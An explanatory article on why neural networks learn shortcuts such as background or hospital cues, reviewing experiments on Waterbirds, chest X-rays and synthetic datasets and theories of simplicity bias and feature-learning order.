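# Why neural networks learn shortcuts when training compute is limited

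## Shortcuts and the parts of a training budget

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training finds a rule for a task, such as sorting photographs or answering questions, by adjusting the parameters until the network's outputs match the labels people have given a set of examples. Often several rules match those labels about equally well, and training can arrive at one that nobody intended. A network meant to recognise cows may respond to grass, since most photographed cows stand on grass, and then miss a cow on a beach. Researchers call this shortcut learning. Longer training, a larger network or more data would have produced the intended rule in some cases, but no amount of any of them would have been enough in others.

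### When a feature is a shortcut

A feature is any property of the input that a network can compute and use to make a prediction, such as a patch of green, the shape of a beak, or the word "not". The core feature determines the label, even when conditions change. A spurious feature is correlated with the label in the training data but may not be elsewhere. A shortcut is a spurious feature that is easier to learn than the core feature and that the trained network relies on. A correlation in the data is not enough to make a feature a shortcut, because the feature may be too hard to extract or the network may have learned to use something else. Only testing the trained network can show whether it relies on the feature.

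The standard worked example is Waterbirds, a set of doctored photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut out pictures of birds and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. The bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. About 240 of the 4,795 training images break this pattern, and only 56 of those show a waterbird on land.

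A classifier that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever it detects water is right on about 95% of the training images. This figure is the shortcut's agreement rate, the share of training examples on which it gives the right label. The classifier scores 100% on the majority groups, where bird and background match, and 0% on the minority groups, where they clash. The 95% average hides this failure, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group has the lowest. Waterbirds is still in use. A few wrong labels can matter a good deal in a group of 56 images, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) includes results on a version of the dataset with corrected labels.

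*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) defines a spurious feature more strictly. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part must carry information about the label that the core part lacks, and after deployment it must carry none. As in the looser definition, shortcut learning means that the predictor relies on the spurious part. Read literally, the stricter definition excludes Waterbirds, because the species fixes the label and the background adds nothing once the bird is identified, in training or afterwards. Networks still rely on the background in Waterbirds, so the looser definition is more useful here.

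The difference between the two definitions does affect whether more compute might help, though. If the background adds no information once the bird is known, a network relies on it because birds are harder to learn than backgrounds, and more training might change that. If the background does add information, the best possible predictor for the training data uses it, no matter how long training lasts.

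### Loss, steps and tests

Training reduces the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. Classification usually uses cross-entropy loss. The network assigns a probability to each label, and the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct label. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training set, a method called empirical risk minimisation.

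Because the training loss is an average over images, a network can remove most of it by using the background alone. A network that assigns probability one half to each label on every Waterbirds image has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If it instead assigns 0.95 to the label that matches the background, its loss is about 0.05 on the 95% of images where that label is correct and 3.00 on the other 5%. The average is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00, or about 0.20, a reduction of more than two thirds. Three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 5% of images where the background is misleading, so learning about birds can still reduce the loss, but by much less than before.

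Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how much the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. One training step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small constant that sets the size of each step. A batch of 128 Waterbirds images holds six or seven minority images on average, and the other 120 or so fit the background rule. Each step changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss most steeply, and nothing in the procedure marks one feature as the intended one.

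Researchers usually test a trained network on a random part of the data that they set aside before training. This is an in-distribution test, because the test examples come from the same source as the training examples, in the same proportions. The background classifier gets 95% accuracy on this test. An out-of-distribution test deliberately changes the conditions. In the Waterbirds test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, so the background classifier is right only half the time.

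### The work that named the problem

Versions of this failure had been known for decades as dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) grouped them as shortcut learning and sorted decision rules into nested sets: those that fit the training data, those that also work on new examples from the same distribution, and those that also work out of distribution. An overfitted rule, which has memorised its training examples, fails on new examples from the same distribution. A shortcut works on those examples but fails out of distribution, so the usual check for overfitting, testing on held-out data from the same distribution, does not catch it.

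Their demonstration uses small images of stars and moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A three-layer fully connected network, in which every pixel has its own weights, easily classifies new images of this kind. Its accuracy falls to chance when the stars and moons appear in other places, which shows that it learned location rather than shape. The moons are also smaller, so a count of white pixels, another spurious feature, would have separated the classes too, but the network did not rely on it.

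Why location? Geirhos and colleagues answer that networks learn the easiest solution, and that ease depends on architecture, training data, loss function and optimiser together. As it stands this is close to circular, unless someone can measure ease without looking at what the network ended up learning. In this example one can get some way by hand. With light objects on a dark ground, a single weighted sum over pixels does the job: positive weights in the two star corners, negative weights in the two moon corners. No such sum recognises a star wherever it stands. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would keep it from taking the location shortcut. A shortcut thus belongs to a pairing of data and network, and the data alone do not settle what it will be. (The general tendency towards simple functions, simplicity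 bias, needs a measure of simplicity before it explains anything.)

The same thing happened by accident in a medical study. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems and tested it on a third. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a random one without. The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the two training systems and 0.815 on X-rays from the third. Pneumonia was much more common in one training system (34.2% of X-rays) than in the other (1.2%), so ranking X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time.

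Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by resampling the training data so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia. The gap between the model's scores at those hospitals and at the outside hospital closed. When the rates differed roughly tenfold, the score rose at the training hospitals but not at the outside one.

The jointly trained network had evidently learned something besides the hospital, because it still scored 0.805 and 0.733 within a single hospital system, where hospital identity is useless. It may have learned signs of disease, or it may have learned to identify the department, which other networks could do and which also correlates with disease rates. Later retellings overstate the result. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular version of the Geirhos paper by three of its authors, describes the classifier as looking only at the metal tokens that hospitals place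 on their X-rays. The number of training steps was not the limit here, since training ran until the loss on held-out images stopped improving. Those images came from the same two hospital systems, so the stopping rule rewarded the shortcut as much as the training did.

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) tested BERT, an early pretrained language model, on a task that gives a claim and a reason and asks which of two further statements connects them. BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below untrained people. With the claim and the reason removed, which leaves no argument to understand, it still scored up to 71%. Much of the signal came from single words. When only one of the two statements contained "not", choosing that statement was right 61% of the time. Niven and Kao then added a copy of every test item with the claim negated and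 the answer switched, so that each such word appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best run fell to 53%.

A cue with an agreement rate of 61%, well below 95%, can still be worth learning when the alternative is hard. Here the alternative was very hard, because the training set had 1,210 items and the intended solution needs knowledge about the world that those items don't supply. BERT had too little training data and had not learned enough in its earlier training to make up for it.

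### What training compute consists of

"Not enough compute" can therefore mean several things. The step budget is the number of parameter updates. Model size is the number of parameters. The data budget is the number of distinct training examples. For language models a simple rule connects them to total training compute, the arithmetic spent on training:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

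A language model's text is divided into tokens, which are words and word fragments. The number of training tokens equals tokens per step times the number of steps. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), and the technical report *CWM* (2025) explains the factor of 6. Running the network forward takes two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradient takes about four, because training needs derivatives with respect to both the weights and the inputs of each layer. The rule leaves out some of the computation for attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to each other. The omitted part grows with the length of the text. The rule also does not carry over directly to convolutional image networks, which reuse each parameter at many positions.

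Kaplan and colleagues' largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and their standard run took 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or about 131 billion tokens in total. By the rule, training that model for a standard run takes 6 × 1.5 billion × 131 billion, or roughly 1.2 × 10²¹ operations. Their text collection held only about 23 billion tokens, so the run repeats it almost six times. The token count in the rule includes these repeats, so the data budget can't be worked out from total compute alone.

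A larger compute budget does not necessarily mean many more training steps. Kaplan and colleagues estimated how to allocate a growing compute budget to get the lowest average loss. For ten times the compute, their fitted exponents give a model about 5.4 times larger, batches 1.7 times larger and only 7% more steps. This method stops training well before convergence, the point at which further steps no longer lower the loss. They note that, in practice, researchers tend to train smaller models for longer. A laboratory that followed the method could multiply its compute by ten and barely reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut that takes more steps to unlearn.

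Results on Waterbirds show the effect of the step budget alone, because model size and data stayed the same. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network already pretrained on other pictures, in batches of 128, so one pass over the data takes 38 steps. After one pass, average test accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the scores of the imaginary classifier that ignores the bird. After 300 passes, or over 11,000 steps, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy had risen to 60.0%, still well below the average.

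By then the network classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. More training steps could improve it little because hardly any loss remained. The network had fitted those 56 images in a way that did not carry over reliably to new ones.

### Fresh data and repeated data

The result depends on those 300 passes reusing the same images. In online training every batch is new, so memorising one waterbird on land does not help the network classify the next. The loss on minority examples can then fall only if the network learns a rule that works on birds it has not seen. More steps also mean more data in online training, so if a shortcut fades, either the extra compute or the extra data could be the cause.

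*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) separates the two by comparing a network trained on fresh samples with one trained for the same number of steps on a fixed, reused set. The gap between their test errors is the effect of reusing data. For language models, earlier work reviewed in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that a few passes over a fixed text collection are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, but that the benefit of further passes falls sharply. The paper's own experiments, on fine-tuning with long worked-out reasoning, found that repeating examples can work better than adding new ones at equal compute.

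Repeating data hurts larger models more. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) finds that how much worse repeated data is than fresh data at equal compute depends on one quantity: the number of passes after the first, times the number of parameters, divided by the number of distinct tokens. All of these measurements concern average performance. A repeated example that is nearly as good as a new one on average may still be much worse for a minority group of 56 images.

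### What "limited" means

Here, a training budget counts as limited if the same architecture, data source, loss and optimiser would learn the core feature with more of some resource, such as steps or data. A network can be short of steps but have enough data, or the reverse. The ResNet-50 was short of steps after one pass over Waterbirds but not after 300, so anything it still lacked by then had to come from something other than more steps.

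Some setups have no such budget. In the stars-and-moons images, the agreement rate is 100%, meaning location gives the right label every time, so a network that uses location can reach zero loss. Adding a million images with the same layout would not change this. Moving some of the stars would change it, and using a convolutional network might, but either change would create a different setup.

Another reason extra compute doesn't fix the pneumonia case is that X-rays show the disease imperfectly, so knowing that an image comes from a hospital where a third of the X-rays show pneumonia improves a prediction about that image. A perfectly trained network with unlimited data from those two hospital systems would still use the hospital, because doing so would make it more accurate on that data.

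## Which features networks prefer when several predict the label

Researchers use "predictivity" to mean how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and "availability" to mean how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. In Waterbirds, the bird is more predictive than the background, but the background is more available. Researchers don't control either property in natural photographs, so several groups have built datasets in which they set one or both, then checked which feature the trained network used.

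### Digits against photographs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) pasted handwritten digits from MNIST above small photographs from CIFAR-10. Every image in one class shows a zero above a car, and every image in the other shows a one above a truck, so either the digit or the photograph is enough to determine the label. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these combined images, then tested them with either the digits or the photographs scrambled. To scramble the digits, they replaced each image's digit with the digit from another randomly chosen image, so that only the photograph still carried information about the label.

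The networks did no better than chance when the digits were scrambled, but scrambling the photographs did not reduce their accuracy and left their confidence in each answer essentially unchanged. One of the four networks reached 95.4% when it had only photographs to learn from, so the photographs were not too hard to learn. Later repeats gave similar results. In *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024), a ResNet-18's answers matched the digit about 99% of the time after 256 passes over the data. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports about 48% accuracy with the digits scrambled and 99.9% with the photographs scrambled.

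As with the stars and moons, the shortcut agrees with the label 100% of the time here, so there are no errors for more training steps to correct. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, networks could improve their accuracy by learning the harder features. The inputs are lists of 50 numbers. One number is simple. In 90% of examples, it is positive for one class and negative for the other. In the remaining 10%, it falls in a narrow band around zero and is unrelated to the label. A classifier that uses only this number can therefore reach at most 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 numbers determines the label perfectly, but its values fall into seven bands that alternate between the classes.

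Small fully connected networks scored 94% to 95% on new data, but their accuracy fell to 50% when the simple number was scrambled, so they had not used the banded numbers. A search over learning rates, batch sizes and other settings did not help. With the simple number removed, the same networks learned the bands from the same number of examples and scored 100%, so both the model size and the amount of data were sufficient to learn them. With the simple number present, the networks scored 98% to 99.9% on their training data, more than that number alone allows. Presumably they had memorised most of the ambiguous examples, much as the ResNet-50 did with its 56 waterbirds on land. Online training might give a different result.

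Shah and colleagues measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces, or straight cuts, that a classifier needs to make the best use of it. The simple feature needs one cut, and the seven-band feature needs six. For a smaller case with one straight feature and one three-band feature, they prove that a network with a single hidden layer classifies almost perfectly after a few steps, while its weights on the banded feature barely move. One class sits in the middle band and the other in the two outer bands, so the banded feature has the same average value for both classes. Early gradients depend mostly on these averages, so the first step misses the bands.

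### Four features with equal predictivity

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) compares more features. Its images show plain shapes on a black background. In the training set, colour, scale, shape and orientation always vary together, so any one of them is enough to predict the label. The test images combine the values freely, so a network's answers show which feature it has learned.

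A fully connected network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer (an image network built on attention) all relied on colour, which matched close to 100% of their answers. The answers of the fully connected network and the transformer matched each of the other features only a third of the time, which is chance with three classes. The ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The ranking hardly changed over ten random starting points. When Scimeca and colleagues let colour vary at random instead of with the label, scale became the preferred feature.

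In the same test on photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three fully accounted for the networks' accuracy, so the networks had probably also found a feature that nobody had labelled.

### How much predictivity a network gives up

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied predictivity and availability separately. For each example, they drew two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matches the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matches it no more often than that. They multiplied each number by its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space and added the results to form the input. To make the shortcut more available, they scaled up its contribution to the input. Even the best possible classifier would put some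 weight on the shortcut, so they counted only reliance beyond that amount as bias.

When both features had a predictivity of 90%, the networks relied too heavily on the shortcut, the feature with the larger scale. They still did so when the shortcut's predictivity was 85% and its scale was 64 times the core feature's. This bias was stronger in deeper networks. Networks with purely linear units showed little bias, but a single hidden layer was enough to produce it, whether the layer used ReLU units, which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero, or tanh units, which follow an S-shaped curve.

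In images, a feature's scale corresponds roughly to its area. Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. The network relied too heavily on the circle when the circle was larger, even when the square was the better predictor. On the Waterbirds dataset, as the background became more predictive, the network's errors grew much faster than the best classifier's would. Making the birds larger, cutting patches out of the background and removing its colour each improved accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings.

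### Why simple functions are common

One explanation of these preferences is that a network computes some function even before training, when its weights are random, and some functions are far more likely than others.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this on functions that take seven binary inputs and return 0 or 1. There are 128 possible inputs and so 2¹²⁸ such functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They drew 100 million random settings of a ten-layer network's weights and recorded which function each one computed. To measure complexity, they compressed the list of 128 outputs with a method of the Lempel-Ziv family, on which common file compressors also rely. The probability P of a function f falls off exponentially with its complexity K, a bound that Scimeca and colleagues credit to Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2019):

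P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here a and b are constants that do not depend on the function. There are far more complex functions than simple ones, since the number with complexity K grows as 2ᴷ. But an ordinary network with random weights is less likely to produce any particular complex function. These two effects nearly cancel, so the network produces a simple function about as often as a complex one. Picking a function uniformly at random would almost always give a complex one.

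Mingard and colleagues tested whether training inherits this bias by weakening it in tanh networks, where larger random starting weights make complex functions more common. They trained networks with the stronger and weaker bias to zero error on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes, and gradient descent did not compensate for the weaker bias. The networks with the stronger bias typically learned a function simpler than the true one. This helps generalisation when the true function is simple, and we would also expect it of a network that settles on a shortcut.

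Scimeca and colleagues apply the counting argument to features. They estimated each feature's complexity as the size of the smallest ResNet that could fit it: 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for scale, 17,600 for shape and more than 273,000 for orientation. The ResNet preferred the features in exactly this order, with the simplest first. They also took networks that had learned one feature, disturbed the weights and retrained them on the ambiguous images. Networks that had learned colour returned to it even after large disturbances, while those that had learned another feature drifted towards colour. Both results fit the idea that colour solutions fill more of the space of possible weights. But they cover only four features in toy images, and the counting argument does not show how many training steps a network needs to leave a shortcut.

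### The kernel account

Another explanation is based on how training on one input changes the network's output on another. The neural tangent kernel measures this effect. Its value for two inputs is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its parameters, one gradient computed at each input. When this value is large, a training step that raises the output on one input also raises it on the other. In a very wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so the kernel at the start determines what the network will learn easily.

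An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of outputs over all inputs that training fits independently of the other patterns. Each has an eigenvalue λ, and the error along it shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. A pattern with ten times the eigenvalue takes a tenth of the time. (The order in which real networks learn features is a subject of its own.)

Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to explain the effect of scale. Let a be a feature's scale and μ the distance of each class's average from zero, which grows with predictivity. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, they derive that the network leans towards the more available feature, feature 1, when

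a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and 85% to μ = 1.04, so by this formula a scale advantage of about 1.24 is enough for the network to prefer the worse predictor. The derivation describes a network that has already fitted these patterns, so the bias is not caused by too few training steps. However, the derivation gives only the direction of the bias. The difference between the features first appears in the ninth derivative of the sensitivity measure, and the proof assumes very little variation within each class. The same method gives no bias for linear networks.

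Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, did find a bias in linear networks. In their model the training examples form clusters, and the shortcut belongs to the clusters with the most examples. Let π be a cluster's share of the examples, m the length of its average input vector, and v the average variance within clusters. If the clusters' average vectors are at right angles and the loss is the squared error, then

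learning speed λ = v + πm²

final weight = πm / (v + πm²)

Suppose that two majority clusters hold 47.5% of the examples each and two minority clusters 2.5% each, as with an agreement rate of 95%, and that m = 1. The outcome then depends on how spread out the clusters are:

| Variance within clusters | Learning speed: majority, minority | Final weight: majority, minority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.476, 0.026 | 0.998, 0.962 |
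| 0.5 | 0.975, 0.525 | 0.487, 0.048 |

In tight clusters, the network learns the majority direction 18 times faster than the minority direction, but the minority direction almost catches up, so more steps would remove the bias. In spread-out clusters, the two speeds differ by less than a factor of two, yet the majority direction ends with ten times the weight. This weighting is already the best linear function for this loss and data, so more steps won't change it. The difference between the two cases also explains the apparent conflict with Hermann and colleagues, whose proof covers only tight clusters.

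Real networks are neither linear nor infinitely wide, so Lim and colleagues measured how closely different labellings of Waterbirds and a face dataset match the top eigenfunctions of a pretrained ResNet-18's kernel. The shortcut labelling matched better than the true one in both datasets. They had chosen the shortcut labelling by inspecting the network's predictions, so the network's high accuracy on it is weak evidence for the theory. The match with the kernel is a separate measurement and does support the theory.

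### Measures of simplicity

All of this work is called simplicity bias research, but each group defines "simple" differently. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues add another measure, total variation, which is the sum of every rise and fall in the network's output along a straight line between two training inputs. It closely tracks the function's frequency, which is how rapidly the output oscillates as the input changes.

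| Measure | What makes a feature or function simple | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pieces | Few straight cuts separate the classes | Shah and colleagues |
| Smallest network | Few parameters suffice to fit it | Scimeca and colleagues |
| Compressed length | Its list of outputs compresses well | Mingard and colleagues |
| Total variation | The output rises and falls little between inputs | Teney and colleagues |
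| Time to learn | Its kernel eigenvalue is large | Lim and colleagues |

The smallest network and the compressed length both stand in for description length, the number of bits needed to write a function down, which nobody can compute exactly. (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use description length to predict how a network's choice changes with the amount of data.)

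The choice of complexity measure hardly matters on small Boolean functions, according to Mingard and colleagues, but it matters elsewhere. Hermann and colleagues' two features each need one straight cut, so counting linear pieces rates them as equally simple, but networks favour the one with the larger scale. In Scimeca and colleagues' images, scale is simpler than shape when measured by network size, but the disturbance test ranks shape as simpler. The clusters above show that the time a feature takes to learn is not enough to tell whether a network will finally rely on it. Teney and colleagues also found networks with equal total variation but different accuracy on photographs of house numbers, so this kind of simplicity does not fully explain a network's preferences.

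Researchers can therefore test a claim that networks prefer simple features only after they choose a measure of simplicity. None of these measures predicts the preferred feature in every experiment.

### Coarse patterns in texture images

For images, frequency can also mean spatial frequency. Low spatial frequencies are gradual changes across the picture, such as shading, and high ones are fine detail. The two meanings are easy to confuse, but a feature with a high spatial frequency can still need only one linear decision boundary, because a single weighted sum of pixels can detect a fine stripe pattern.

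Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, studied tasks in which fine texture matters more than overall shape, such as classifying tissue slides, fabrics and types of ground. Networks trained from scratch relied on a few of the lowest frequencies for most of their accuracy. When the researchers deleted those frequencies from both the training and the test images, accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10%. Deleting frequencies cannot add information, so the networks trained on full images already had the information needed to reach the higher accuracy. On test images with artificial fog, which mostly alters low frequencies, accuracy rose by up to 40%.

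The result held for several architectures, optimisers and settings. Shah and colleagues had found with the banded numbers that a simple feature can lower accuracy even when conditions stay the same, and this result extends their finding from synthetic data to real images. How much the simple feature lowers accuracy depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, where the shapes of objects matter more, deleting low frequencies raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, while accuracy varied by 0.3 points between runs.

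### Changing the preference

The optimiser has some effect on which feature a network prefers. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) used a version of the digit-and-photograph images in which the digit predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and the photograph always does. Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, gave better worst-group accuracy than plain stochastic gradient descent. Shah and colleagues had found the same reliance on the digit across optimisers, but in their images the digit always predicted the label correctly.

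Teney and colleagues replaced ReLU, the usual activation function (the curve each unit applies to its input), with a curve shaped by an outer training loop. They scored each candidate curve on images in which the CIFAR photograph predicted the label but the digit did not. A fully connected network with ReLU used only the digits and did no better than chance on the photographs. With the learned curve, the same network made substantial use of the photographs, though it was less accurate on them than a network trained on photographs alone. The method requires knowing in advance which feature is the right one. Its effect also fades with more training steps, and the network eventually went back to relying mainly on the digits.

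Weakening the preference for simplicity does not always help. On ordinary image classification, the best activation functions that Teney and colleagues found starting from ReLU were close to those already in common use and brought little improvement. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) compared pretrained image models on pictures from wildlife cameras. A stronger simplicity bias helped the ResNets, but the vision transformer, which had a stronger bias to begin with, did better when that bias was reduced.

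In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) did get networks to use the photographs in Shah and colleagues' original images, where the digit always predicts the label. A layer's weights respond most strongly to a few directions in its input. Yunis trained a four-layer network, recorded the three strongest directions in each layer, and then trained a new network that could not use them. Yunis repeated this, forbidding more directions each round. In the early rounds, exchanging the zeros and ones in the test images reversed nearly every prediction. Exchanging the cars and trucks changed nothing in those rounds, but in the later rounds it produced errors on more than 70% of images.

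The networks began to use the photographs only after Yunis had blocked most of the directions that carried the digits. Accuracy on normal test images fell in the process, because the photographs are harder to classify. Muon, a recent optimiser designed to strengthen the weaker directions, did not get the networks to use the photographs. The number of training steps was not the obstacle either, since each round ran for 2,000 passes over the data.

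## The order in which gradient descent learns features

Gradient descent learns some features faster than others. If training stops after a fixed number of steps, the network has learned the faster features but not the slower ones. Whether it ends up with a shortcut therefore depends partly on whether it learns the shortcut or the core feature first.

### A two-layer linear network

The order is easiest to calculate in a linear network with two layers, which multiplies its input by one set of weights and then by another, with no activation function in between. Take one direction in the input and one in the output that vary together across the training data, and let s be the strength of that relationship. Let u be the first layer's weight for this pair of directions and v the second layer's. The network's overall response is a = uv, and its squared-error loss for this component is

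loss = ½(s − uv)²

Gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight at these rates, where t is the number of steps times the learning rate:

du/dt = v(s − uv)

dv/dt = u(s − uv)

By the product rule, a changes at the rate (u² + v²)(s − a). Weights that start equal stay equal, so u² and v² both equal a, and

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

The response grows almost exponentially while it is small and levels off as it approaches s. From a starting value a₀, the solution is

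a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st))

A full network has many such components, and each follows the equation separately. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives the derivation for whole weight matrices, a result that goes back to Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2014).

Suppose one component has strength 4, another has strength 1, and both start at 0.001. The table gives each component's response as a share of its final value.

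| Time t | Component with s = 4 | Component with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 5.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 6 | 100% | 99.4% |

At t = 2, the network has learned the strong component almost completely and has barely started on the weak one. The loss has already fallen by about 95%, so training looks nearly finished. A run that stops at this point learns at least half of any component with strength above about 1.9. Doubling the number of steps lowers that threshold to about 0.84. Learning takes longer when the starting weights are smaller. From a starting value of one millionth, the weak component reaches the halfway point at t = 6.9 instead of 3.5.

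The gap comes from having two layers. In a one-layer network, the same data would give da/dt = s − a, and both components would be 86% learned at t = 2. With two layers, each layer's weight multiplies the other's gradient, so a component grows faster once it has grown a little.

### What the linear case leaves out

The derivation assumes that the input directions are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that the weights start out small and already aligned with the components. But a shortcut and a core feature that predict the same label are usually correlated, so the weight on the shortcut can rise early and then fall once the network learns to predict the label better from the core feature. The equation above cannot show this fall, because each response only grows towards its own s. It shows how more steps add a missing core feature, but not whether they also remove the shortcut.

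A linear network also can't learn a feature that no weighted sum can detect, such as Shah and colleagues' three-band feature, which has a strength of zero. Finally, the components here grow independently, but in a real classifier a learned shortcut can slow the learning of the core feature.

### Early training in real networks

Early in training, nonlinear networks behave much like linear ones. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured how much of a network's early success a linear classifier can explain. They defined this as the information the network's predictions give about the labels, minus the information those predictions still add once the linear classifier's predictions are known.

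In one task, a convolutional network learned to tell apart two groups of five CIFAR-10 classes. When the network's performance first matched that of the linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80% of it. A random classifier with the same accuracy would have explained 31%. The 80% is somewhat generous, because the linear classifier used for this task was the one that best fitted the network at that moment. The result requires only that the network's answers agree with those of a linear classifier on most images, so its decision boundary need not be linear at this stage.

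They then compared an 18-layer ResNet with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each smaller network explained nearly all of the ResNet's performance up to some point in training and a smaller share after that, although the stages were less distinct for the four-layer and six-layer networks.

The original networks kept agreeing with the linear classifier even after they had fitted every training image. Nakkiran and colleagues see this as one reason that networks generalise well, and they prove a version of it for a simple dataset. In this dataset, one input number matches the label in all but a fraction p of the examples, and the others only distinguish the examples from one another. A linear classifier trained on few examples eventually fits all of them, including those where the input number and label don't match, but its accuracy on new data is 1 − p. If p is 5%, the matching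 input number acts like a shortcut that agrees with the label 95% of the time. More training steps would not improve this accuracy, because the data contain no better feature.

### Averages first, finer statistics later

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) describes the order in terms of the statistics of the data. A network first uses the simplest statistic, the mean of each class, which is its average image. It then uses the covariances, which describe how pairs of pixels vary together, and later higher-order statistics, which involve three or more pixels at once. The paper calls this tendency the distributional simplicity bias.

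To test it, they made imitations of CIFAR-10 that preserve more and more of these statistics. The crudest matches only the mean and covariance of each class, so its images look like coloured noise. Two closer imitations come from image generators. They trained a ResNet-18 on each imitation and on the real images, always from the same starting weights, and tested every network on real images.

| Training images | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real images |
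|---|---|
| Correct means and covariances only | about 50 |
| Images from a generative adversarial network | about 1,000 |
| Images from a diffusion model | about 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, the network trained on real photographs learned nothing useful that it couldn't have learned from the noise images. At 128 images per step, that is about an eighth of one pass over the data. A vision transformer went through the same progression, and a ResNet-18 pretrained on other photographs went through it faster.

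This progression can occur without the learned function becoming more complex. Refinetti and colleagues also trained a single artificial neuron, whose decision boundary is always a straight line, to separate points drawn from two rectangles. Training first set the line's direction from the class means, then turned it to account for the covariances, and finally used higher-order statistics to bring it to the best position. They explain this sequence by expanding the neuron's gradient in powers of its weights, where the early terms contain only means and covariances. They doubt that the expansion explains the sequence in deep networks, where it breaks down early in training.

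The later statistics can take a long time to learn. In an experiment in *Sliding down the stairs* (2024), a two-layer network learned to separate two classes that differed in mean, covariance and higher-order statistics, each along a separate direction. It learned the three differences in that order, with long plateaus in the test error. The higher-order signal came last even though it had the highest signal-to-noise ratio, 10 compared with 1 for the mean. If training had stopped on a plateau, the network would not have learned this signal, and the flat error curve would not have shown that more steps could help.

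*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) reports that early in training, networks classify artificial images well when those images match real ones only in their low-order statistics, but that they later lose this ability. This is compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that networks keep their early linear classifier. That finding came from tests on ordinary images, where simple and complex cues usually indicate the same label, so a network could switch from simple cues to complex ones and still agree with the linear classifier. The finding therefore does not prove that a network goes on using an early shortcut. Images in which the cues conflict are a better test.

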